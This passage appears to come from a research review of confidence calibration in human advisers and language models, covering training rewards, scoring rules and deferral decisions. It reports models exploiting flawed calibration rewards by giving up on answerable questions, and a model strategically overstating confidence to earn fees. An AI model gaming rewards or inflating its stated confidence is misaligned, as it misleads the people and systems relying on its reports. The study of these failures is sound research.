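When people could buy feedback, an adviser's confidence also discouraged them from checking. Of those with a doubtful adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards a doubtful one. The adviser's confidence made no difference to how far buyers moved, though buyers may have been more careful people to begin with. An adviser who overstates her confidence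 is thus more likely to persuade the client and less likely to be found out.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively regard a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one, although this effect disappears when the situation is fairly certain. An adviser who knows her listeners think this way might therefore do better to sound less sure, but that wouldn't necessarily make her report more honest.

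### Evidence from working life

Outside an experiment, it is hard to find out what an adviser privately believed. Van Zant asked professional advisers, in fields such as finance, law, consulting and sales, to describe two occasions at work when they were uncertain about something on which someone had asked their advice. On one occasion, their business, job, bonus or promotion depended on convincing the person of their expertise, and on the other it didn't. They then said whether they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified, less, or the right amount.

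Van Zant analysed answers from 94 people. Of these, 37% admitted to overstating their confidence when something depended on it, and 16% admitted to doing so when nothing did. Roughly one in eight said they had understated it, with no detectable difference between the two situations.

Van Zant encouraged honest answers by promising donations to charity that would grow with truthfulness, as judged by a formula that compares each person's answer with the group's answers and its predictions of what others would say. The 21-point difference could still come partly from memory, because people trying to recall a time when a great deal depended on convincing a client may be more likely to remember one when they exaggerated. The question also measured how often people exaggerate, but not by how much.

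An experiment on car insurance suggests that people misreport more when they are unsure of the true answer. Heger, Slonim and Tausch (2022), in *Self-serving dishonesty*, gave American car owners the kind of questionnaire that insurers use to set premiums. For some, each step towards a safer-looking answer typically added $10 to a bonus that a few of them would receive. Others got the same bonus whatever they answered. On average, the answers of those with an incentive were worth almost $30 more. Most of this came from two of the eleven questions, on how far they had driven in five years and what their car was worth, which were also the ones people felt least sure about. They shifted their answers by about $10 on each of these, compared with about $1 on each of the rest.

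Heger and colleagues also asked how confident people were in their answers. The average was 6.73 out of 7 with the incentive and 6.74 without it, but stated confidence didn't affect what anyone received, so this doesn't establish that people report it honestly when they would gain by misstating it. The answers themselves are more relevant, because drivers skewed uncertain estimates, such as their car's value, in their own favour while staying close to the truth about things like their age. Stated confidence probably leaves even more room for this, since few people could say whether they are really 70% or 75% sure.

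### How much of human miscalibration comes from incentives

In Van Zant's ten-round experiment, advisers stated an average confidence of about 82%. The figures for the whole sample imply about 79% for the private group, who had no audience and nothing to gain from sounding sure. Accuracy was 53%, so the private group was overconfident by about 26 points. By this rough estimate, having a client to win over added about 3 points, or roughly a tenth of the advisers' total overconfidence.

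That share would be higher on a task that people judge well in private. These share prices were almost unpredictable, which left a lot of room for sincere error, and the prize was only a $50 raffle. The comparison also leaves out any effect of incentives on the beliefs themselves, such as the one Soldà and colleagues found. However, Van Zant reports that direct evidence of deliberate exaggeration had been surprisingly hard to find, and that earlier failed attempts mostly remain unpublished. The successful experiments may therefore make deliberate exaggeration look more common or larger than it is.

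Sincere errors in confidence can also go in either direction. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people tend to overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. An expert who deals mainly with easy cases might therefore look cautious, and one who deals mainly with hard cases might look boastful, even if neither has a reason to mislead. A gap between confidence and accuracy in a profession's records is weak evidence of a motive to mislead unless the gap changes when that motive changes.

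A small deliberate exaggeration can matter when it is added to a large sincere one. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.4, if 3 points are added to accurate reports, the decider loses about 0.0005 per case, because accepting the extra cases is barely worse than deferring. If the reports are already 26 points too high, the same 3 points add a loss of about 0.008 per case, because the extra cases have a success probability of only 11% to 14%. The sincere error still causes most of the loss, at about 0.034 per case.

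## How training shapes the confidence that language models state

A language model's incentives come mostly from what its training rewarded. It gains nothing when a user accepts its answer, whereas a human adviser who exaggerates usually hopes to gain something, such as a sale. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting tendencies remain after training ends and the scoring stops.

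An overconfident model may therefore state high confidence because training rewarded it, regardless of who is asking. It may also adjust its confidence to stakes described in the prompt, but showing this requires different evidence.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Developers usually train models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions on which its best guess has a 25% chance of being right. Guessing every time earns about 25 points and produces about 75 false answers, while abstaining earns nothing.

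In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026; an earlier version circulated in 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that grading models on accuracy alone is a large part of why they still confidently state falsehoods. The great majority of the popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way, and developers use benchmark scores to decide which models to release. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

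Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. By the deferral formula, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A credit of t for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, sets the same threshold.

They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When the questions stated a credit for abstaining, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

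This argument explains why models guess, but not why they state high confidence in their guesses. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 50% or 100% sure, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages overstating confidence.

In practice, confidence rises anyway. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used right-or-wrong grading to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answers. After training, the model was right 63% of the time, its calibration error was 37 points, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would produce the same figures.

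The calibration error was even larger before training, at 53 points, but it fell only because the model got more answers right. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose from 40 to 46 points. Since the reward did not depend on stated confidence, this rise must be a side effect of training. One possible cause is that training rewards reasoning that settles firmly on an answer, and a model that has just argued for an answer then states high confidence in it.

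### Training on preferences

Developers also train chat models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, or on scores from a second model that imitates those judgements. In this kind of training, the tone of a response can affect the reward directly. A rater who doesn't check the responses is in much the same position as the participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment who received no feedback and mostly trusted whoever sounded sure.

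Suppose a rater gives every hedged answer 0.7, right or wrong. She gives a confident answer 1, or 0 if she checks it and finds it wrong. If she checks every answer, a confident answer scores higher on average only when its chance of being right is above 70%. If she checks 40% of them, that threshold falls to 25%, because she misses most confident mistakes.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues in general terms that if the reward favours confidence and fluency over accuracy, training will produce detailed fabrications. It adds that models used as judges often miss subtle factual errors and rate longer answers higher. Even WildBench, a benchmark that gives partial credit on a 10-point scale, appears to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor fabrications.

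This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of today's overconfidence comes from preference training, and the older measurements are mixed. According to Damani and colleagues, studies from 2019 and 2025 found that initially well-calibrated models tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. But Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the confidence preference-trained models stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers.

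Preference training can also reduce overconfidence if the preferences depend on whether the answer is right. LACIE, a 2024 method of this kind, rewards a model according to how much a simulated listener believes it, and teaches it not to sound convincing when it is unsure. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used LACIE to retrain three models of about 8 billion parameters each. The models' calibration error, averaged over five sets of questions, fell by 4 to 7 points but remained between 24 and 37.

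### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

If training leaves stated confidence unpriced, an obvious remedy is to put a price on it. Damani and colleagues give the model 1 for a right answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one and a stated confidence of q,

reward = y − (q − y)².

A right answer stated with 70% confidence earns 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

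p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore does best to report q = p, which earns it p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the same reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25.

Accuracy and calibration compete if the reward consists only of the squared-error penalty. A model that has an 80% chance of being right and honestly states 80% confidence then loses 0.16 on average. It could lose nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, because its stated confidence would match the outcome exactly.

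Adding 1 for a right answer doesn't always solve this. Suppose the reward combines it with the logarithmic score, which is also proper. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, an honest report earns

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31.

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns a reward of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this earns a higher reward on average than giving the best answer when that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Doubling the squared-error penalty creates the same problem below a 50% chance.

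They also give a test for a safe design. The reward must be proper, and at zero stated confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. This is enough because right answers earn more as confidence rises and wrong ones earn less, so a right answer then earns more at every confidence above zero. The design of Damani and colleagues just passes, since both answers earn exactly 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the penalty makes it fail, because the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one 0. The logarithmic score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero.

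This family of rewards is closely related to the stated penalties of Kalai and colleagues. If a model faces a separate quiz for every threshold t between 0 and 1, each with a penalty of t/(1 − t), then stating a confidence of 70% commits it to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining in the rest. If the quizzes are weighted in proportion to 1 − t, so that those with severe penalties count least, their results add up to exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward of this kind is such a weighted sum, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

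### What models did under flawed rewards

Damani and colleagues had tried some unsafe rewards without seeing clear evidence that models exploited them. Tan and colleagues did see it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on a variant of HotpotQA in which the questions are harder when the removed passages were the relevant ones:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
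|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that stops trying to answer questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0.

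That may be a reasonable answer to a question the model would probably get wrong, but the reward has accidentally set a deferral threshold. In the running example, the decider wants every answer with at least a 40% chance of being right. A model trained with the doubled penalty should withhold answers between 40% and 50%, and one trained with the logarithmic score should withhold all answers up to 65%.

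Training can also fail much more severely. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, even on the easy problems in the set. When trained for correctness alone, the model got 53% of those easy problems right. On easier mathematics, the doubled penalty did almost no harm. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when a model will exploit a flawed reward.

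A reward can make honesty optimal and still penalize overstatement more than understatement. Squared error penalizes both equally, so a model that believes 70% loses 0.04 by stating either 50% or 90%. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that adds up the quizzes with equal weights, which gives severe penalties more influence. Under this reward, the model loses about 0.13 by stating 90% and only 0.05 by stating 50%. A perfectly trained model would state its true belief under both rewards, but training is imperfect, and in most of the tests, models were less overconfident when the reward penalized overstatement more heavily. This caution also reduced accuracy on the difficult mathematics problems, where accuracy on the easy ones fell to 33% even though giving up was never advantageous.

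### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table gives the results of Damani and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B before training and after each kind of training. Familiar questions resemble those used in training, and calibration error is in points:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
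| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA, with squared error | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| None | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Mathematics, with squared error | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

On familiar questions, the scoring rule made the model far better calibrated and lowered its accuracy by less than one point. It also improved discrimination, raising the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 with right-or-wrong training to 0.69. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still more than 20 points, about half of what right-or-wrong training produced. When the model attempted the same unfamiliar question more than once, it sometimes gave different answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

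Damani and colleagues also instructed the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number. This reduced calibration error, but the scoring-rule reward reduced it much more. On HotpotQA, the instruction lowered the error of the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the scoring rule had an error of 9 points without the instruction and 3 with it.

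Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison on mathematics with three models. Each cell gives the result of right-or-wrong training first and of training with squared error second:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 54.8% | 40 / 22 | 47.6% / 46.0% | 50 / 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% / 66.0% | 32 / 16 | 47.2% / 51.0% | 48 / 22 |
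| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% / 52.1% | 35 / 29 | 40.5% / 42.1% | 53 / 28 |

The improvement in calibration holds up, but accuracy on familiar questions fell more than in the original study, by 7 points for the Llama model. The proof that accuracy and honesty don't conflict applies to the best possible model under the reward, but a real training run has a limited number of steps to improve both.

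Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalizes any difference between this confidence and the confidence in the answer when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The method reduced the calibration error on other questions to between 16 and 19 points and recovered some of the lost accuracy. But the added penalties mean that the reward is no longer proper. If both have the same weight as the squared error, a model that believes its answer is 70% likely to be right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 58%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a bias towards low reports that offsets the models' overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. The same bias would worsen the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated.

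Another approach is to train only the stated confidence. Li and colleagues let the model answer first and then apply a squared-error penalty to the probabilities it assigns to each possible confidence number. Because the answer is already fixed, the penalty doesn't reward the model for choosing a wrong one. On HotpotQA, this training reduced calibration error from 48 points to 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63 to 42 for Qwen2.5-7B. On grade-school mathematics, which neither model had seen in this training, the error fell from 19 points to 13 for Llama and stayed at 13 for Qwen.

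All of these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. They show that the choice of reward can greatly change stated confidence, and that the change carries over only partly to new kinds of questions.

### Stakes stated in the prompt

Users may have little success changing the habits a model learned in training by stating the penalty for a mistake in the prompt. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that models hardly reacted to such penalties. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference either.

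Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that the way the prompt expresses the stakes matters. They told GPT-5 mini that a right answer was worth 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4, and asked it factual questions about often obscure subjects. If the model abstained, they then made it guess, so they could tell which abstentions had prevented an error. The next table shows what happened when they changed one payoff at a time. The second column is the threshold that the formula (D − F) / (S − F) gives for each set of payoffs:

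| Payoffs (right, wrong, abstain) | Best threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

A hundredfold increase in the credit for abstaining had a large effect, but the same increase in the penalty had no visible effect, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. The model was still far from maximizing its points. In the last row, an abstention is worth 40 times as much as a right answer, yet the model answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right. In the second row, it should have guessed at almost everything, but it withheld 40% of its wrong answers.

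Besides giving credit for abstaining, the full prompt asked for the model's confidence and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, the share of the model's answers that were false fell from 53% to 36%, and the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 56%. When Zong and colleagues left out the request for confidence, the model answered only 25% of questions. Stating its confidence seems to have helped the model tell which questions it could safely answer.

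These results help to explain why the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Their main test also described the stakes as a credit for abstaining. However, they report that a small trial with penalties gave similar results, so the wording may not be the only reason. They also used larger models than most of those Wang and colleagues tested. Even so, when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

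These results mean that users can't rely on a warning that errors have serious consequences to make today's models more careful. They don't refute the proposal to state penalties in benchmarks, which is mainly meant to change which behaviour developers reward. A model that has rarely been rewarded for abstaining may not yet have learned to use information about penalties.

### Why a fee moves the number and a penalty doesn't

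The finding that stated confidence does not change with penalties does not necessarily conflict with the results of the Confidence Game, because the two experiments rewarded different things. In the Confidence Game, Arghal and colleagues found that a model often claimed high confidence in tasks it would probably fail when this could earn it a fee.

In the Confidence Game, the fee depended on the stated confidence, but in the test by Wang and colleagues, stated confidence had no effect on the score. A model that was 60% confident would have scored the same in that test by stating 20% or 95%, so even a selfish model could leave the number unchanged, as an honest one would. Unchanged confidence under a penalty is therefore no evidence that a model would be honest if the number affected its reward.

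Zong and colleagues did find that adding the payoffs to their prompt reduced the calibration error of the reports over all questions from 17 to 10 points. This doesn't necessarily mean that the payoffs made the model more honest. The model abstained more often with the payoffs, so more of its reports came from the follow-up question, which asked for a best guess after it had said it didn't know. That alone could have lowered the confidence it reported.

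### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied with difficulty, as it does in research on people. The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easy science questions.

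A model's measured calibration therefore depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the quality of the model. On the very hard exam questions that Wang and colleagues used, the calibration errors of ten models ranged from 47 to 85 points. These results don't show that the models are that badly calibrated in everyday use.

Michael and colleagues wanted to vary only the difficulty, so they asked models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability for every guess, so the researchers didn't have to estimate it from a sample of outcomes.

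Five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of about 4 points on this test, compared with 15 for six ordinary chat models, although the two groups guessed almost equally well. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst calibrated: its stated confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. Even with the reasoning models included, average confidence for the narrowest range was 34%, while the true probability was about 10%.

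The good result for reasoning models is hard to reconcile with the damage that right-or-wrong training did to small models in the other experiments. Commercial developers don't publish every reward they use, and they may well train for calibration too. A model can also work out probabilities about life expectancy from well-known statistics, which it can't do for an obscure fact. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not describe the newest ones.

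### Telling a habit from a strategy

A high calibration error can't show whether a model is following a habit from training or pursuing some advantage. Even selective behaviour may be a habit. The models that answered "Unknown" to hard questions had been rewarded for this in training, so the response could have become automatic even though they seemed to be weighing the odds.

An experiment can distinguish strategic reporting from a fixed habit by keeping the questions the same and changing the incentives. Suppose a prompt offers a fee for acceptance and a payment for accuracy, set so that it is worth overstating confidence by up to 30 points to gain acceptance. If the decider accepts at a stated confidence of 40%, a strategic model should state 40% when it believes anything between 10% and 40%. If the prompt raises the threshold to 60%, the model should state 60% when its belief is between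 30% and 60%. If the fee rewards deferral instead, the model should understate its confidence. A model with a fixed habit would report the same numbers in all three cases.

The payoffs should also be unfamiliar, because a model whose training often linked fees with confident answers might inflate its reports whenever a prompt mentions a fee, without working out whether this would earn it more. GPT-5 mini's behaviour under the credit for abstaining looks more like this kind of reaction than a calculation. It abstained more when the credit rose to 40, but it still answered many questions when no answer could be worth giving. The model in the Confidence Game came closer to strategy, because in the main version of the prompt it nearly always chose the report that was best by its own estimates, but the prompt had told it to maximize its fees. To test whether training has given a model that aim,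 an experimenter would have to describe the fee without telling the model to pursue it.

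## What distorted confidence does to deferral decisions

For the decider, still being able to work out which cases to accept matters more than whether a distortion comes from habit or strategy. A small distortion can make this impossible, even though some large ones don't.

In the running example, a case is worth accepting if its success probability is at least 0.4, and with honest reports the decider earns 0.18 more than by always deferring. The table shows the effects of four distortions. The last column assumes that the decider knows the distortion and picks the best threshold for it, but can't tell reporters apart.

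| Distortion | Calibration error | Payoff with threshold 0.4 | Payoff with best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Everyone adds 0.1 | 9.5 points | 0.175 | 0.18 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 100% | 25 points | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Everyone between 0.2 and 0.6 says 0.4 | 0 points | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Half add 0.2 and half subtract 0.2 | 6 points | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Calibration error is a poor measure of the lasting damage to deferral decisions. The decider can completely correct for the distortion with the largest calibration error, but not for the one with zero error.

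### Distortions that the decider can undo

If every reporter adds 0.1 to their confidence, a decider that would defer below 0.4 with honest reports should defer below 0.5 instead. It then accepts exactly the same cases. Reporters whose true confidence is above 0.9 can't add the full 0.1, so they all report 1.0, but this does no harm because the decider would accept all of their cases anyway.

The same correction works for any strictly increasing distortion, meaning one where a higher belief always leads to a higher report. Suppose everyone reports a confidence halfway between their belief and 1, so that a belief of 0.4 becomes a report of 0.7. No report is then below 0.5, so a decider that keeps its old threshold of 0.4 accepts everything. Raising the threshold to 0.7 restores the decisions it would have made from undistorted reports.

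Some deciders don't need to know how stated confidence is distorted. Suppose human reviewers have time for 40% of cases, and the decider sends them the 40% with the lowest stated confidence. A strictly increasing distortion doesn't change the ranking of cases by confidence, so the reviewers get the same cases they would get without it.

Reporters who inflate to win acceptance will aim for the new threshold, though, so the right adjustment for them is harder to find.

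### Pooling destroys information

In the fourth row of the table, every reporter with a belief between 0.2 and 0.6 says 0.4. These cases succeed 40% of the time, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. But only half of the cases are worth accepting, and the decider has to treat them all alike. It loses 0.02 either by accepting the bad ones or by passing up the good ones.

Pooling does no harm if all the pooled cases are on the same side of the threshold. If everyone with confidence above 0.6 said 0.8 instead, this decider would lose nothing, because it would accept all those cases anyway. A decider for whom deferral is worth 0.8 would be worse off. It would gain 0.02 over always deferring if reports were honest, but nothing if they were pooled, because the pooled cases succeed exactly 80% of the time.

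A signal is garbled if someone made it from another signal, by merging values or adding noise, without looking at the truth again. A garbled signal can't be worth more than the original, because anyone who has the original could garble it themselves and act on the result. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved the converse, that if signal A is at least as valuable as signal B for every possible decision, B must be a garbled version of A.

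If everyone adds 0.1 to their stated confidence, a decider who knows this can subtract it. But if every belief between 0.2 and 0.6 is reported as 0.4, the decider can't work out which belief lies behind a given report. With more records, the decider could estimate how often these pooled cases succeed, but not which ones will. For the same reason, no user of the Confidence Game's agent, however sophisticated, could recover the 71% of the loss that Arghal and colleagues attribute to destroyed information. To tell pooled cases apart, the decider needs another source of information, such as a second opinion.

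### Averaging over many thresholds

The developer of a language model doesn't know which thresholds its users will apply. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore propose a score that averages the value of decisions over all of them, the Behavioral Alignment Score. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, an imaginary user accepts the answer if the stated confidence s is at least t. As with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −t/(1 − t) and abstaining 0. Averaging over all thresholds with equal weight gives

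score if right = s
score if wrong = s + ln(1 − s).

An answer stated with 70% confidence scores 0.70 if it is right and −0.50 if it is wrong. At 99%, the scores are 0.99 and −3.62. For an answer with stated confidence s and probability p of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so the score is proper. The formula is the same as that of the equally weighted quizzes Tan and colleagues used as a training reward, but Wu and colleagues use it to compare finished models.

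Always abstaining scores 0, so a negative score means users would do better on average by ignoring the model than by taking its confidence at face value. All twelve models tested had negative scores on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini, but scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on multiple-choice medical questions.

The score can distinguish models that look alike on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy, calibration error and ranking quality, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama's stated confidence was close to 100% on more of its wrong answers. A wrong answer at 95% scores −2.05 and one at 99.9% scores −5.91, although the difference hardly affects the calibration error. The difference doesn't matter to a decider with a threshold of 0.4, who accepts both answers and loses the same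 amount on each. Wu and colleagues allow for this by letting the evaluator weight some thresholds more than others.

The score uses stated confidence without correcting it, so it also penalizes distortions that a decider could undo. Wu and colleagues tested how much a correction would help with five models. They replaced each stated confidence with the frequency of right answers, estimated on a separate set of questions, without reversing the order of any two confidence values. On SimpleQA, this cut Llama's calibration error from 68 points to 1.5 and raised its score from −2.97 to 0.02.

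But Llama would also have scored about 0.02 if it had reported 19.4% confidence, its overall accuracy, on every question (0.194 + 0.806 ln 0.806 ≈ 0.02). The other four models scored between 0 and 0.03. Relabelling stopped users from accepting bad answers, but the reports contained very little information about which answers were good.

### Distortions that differ or drift

A correction can also fail because the distortion varies between sets of questions. Llama was overconfident by 68 points on SimpleQA, but its calibration error on the medical questions was less than 4 points. A decider that learned its correction from SimpleQA would reject medical answers that are right 84% of the time.

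In the last row of the table, one group of reporters adds 0.2 to its beliefs and the other subtracts 0.2. A report of 0.4 therefore means a belief of 0.2 from the first group and 0.6 from the second. For reports between 0.2 and 0.8, the errors cancel and the combined reliability table shows perfect calibration. No single threshold earns the decider more than 0.16. If the decider can tell the groups apart, it can set a threshold of 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second and get back to 0.18.

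The decider therefore needs separate records for each reporter and each kind of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's errors ran in opposite directions on loan applications and Wikipedia comments, so those two tasks also need separate records. But dividing the outcomes into more groups leaves fewer in each, which makes the corrections less precise.

A correction can also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to its stated confidence, and the decider has moved the deferral threshold to 0.5 to compensate. If an update removes the added 0.1, the decider will wrongly defer cases between 0.4 and 0.5 and lose 0.005. If the update makes the model add 0.3 instead, the decider will accept every case above 0.2 and lose 0.02.

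### Choosing the most confident reporter

Distorted confidence is less likely to change a threshold decision when a reporter's accuracy is far above the threshold, but it can still change which reporter the decider picks. Suppose one reporter is right 70% of the time and says so, while another is right 60% of the time and says 75%. With a threshold of 40%, the decider is right to accept an answer from either. But if it must choose between them and picks the one reporting higher confidence, its chance of success falls from 70% to 60%. If both had overstated their confidence by the same amount, it would still have picked the better reporter, so the error comes from the difference between their distortions.

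Choosing among many reporters makes this worse. Suppose that one in ten reporters inflates in this way and the other nine are honest, and that the decider always follows the highest report:

| Number of reporters | Chance that an inflator wins | Average stated confidence of the winner | Winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 41% | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 73.3% | 63.5% |
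| 20 | 88% | 74.4% | 61.2% |

When a decider defers to the most confident of several reporters, adding reporters raises the chosen one's stated confidence but lowers its accuracy, because a single reporter that inflates its confidence is enough to outrank all the honest ones. With 20 reporters, the decider would do better to pick one at random.

A decider that selects the model with the highest stated confidence should expect that confidence to be too high, even if every model's reports are unbiased. Suppose ten models are each right 60% of the time, and their stated confidence varies at random between 45% and 75%. The reports average 60%, but the highest of the ten averages about 72%.

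Choosing the right model for each question could, in principle, improve accuracy a lot. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) ran eight small language models on four sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the best single model answered 61% of questions correctly, while at least one of the eight was right on 91%. Some of that gap is luck, because eight models guessing independently among four options would include at least one right answer 90% of the time.

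Shihab and colleagues then tested routers, which are programs that predict from a question which model will answer it correctly. The best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap across question sets. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose a plausible continuation of a text, this was a gain of 2.6 percentage points. A decider that switched from such a router to the models' own stated confidence could easily lose more than that if one model persistently inflated its confidence.

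### Cascades and learned deferral

The simplest deferral systems apply a threshold to one model's confidence. A cascade uses several models. A small one answers first, and if its confidence is below the threshold, the question goes to a larger one. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) cites research in which simple confidence measures compared well with specially trained routers at choosing which questions to pass on.

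The weakness of this method is that it ignores how well the larger model would do. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that the best rule is to defer when

P(large model right) − P(small model right) > cost of deferring.

Suppose deferring carries a penalty of 0.1, with a correct answer worth 1. On one question, the small model has a 50% chance of being right and the large model has a 90% chance. On another, both have a 30% chance. Only the first question is worth deferring, but any threshold on the small model's confidence that defers the first question also defers the second.

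Jitkrittum and colleagues also show when a threshold is good enough. If ranking all questions by the small model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the large model, some threshold on that chance does as well as the best rule at any given rate of deferral. The two rankings agree if the large model is equally reliable on every question, as the running example assumes by giving deferral a constant value of 0.4. A threshold can fail if the large model does well on only some subjects, or if some questions have official answers so unreliable that neither model can do better than chance. It can also fail if the questions differ from those in training and a given level of confidence from the small model no longer corresponds to the same chance of being right.

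Learned deferral deals with this by also estimating the fallback's accuracy. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system on examples that include a human expert's answers, so that it learns to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right. Because the system learns to answer and to defer at the same time, it can concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. A simple model trained to answer every kind of case may learn none of them well, and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards can't fix that.

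Because retraining a large model is expensive, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains only the deferral rule. The rule takes into account whether the expert can resolve the uncertainty in a case, because deferring is pointless if the expert would be as uncertain as the model. *CARGO* (2025), a system for choosing among language models, uses the question to predict how good each model's answer will be. Its best predictor identified the best model for 58% of questions and ranked it in the top two for 84%. When the two highest predictions are close, another program chooses between them.

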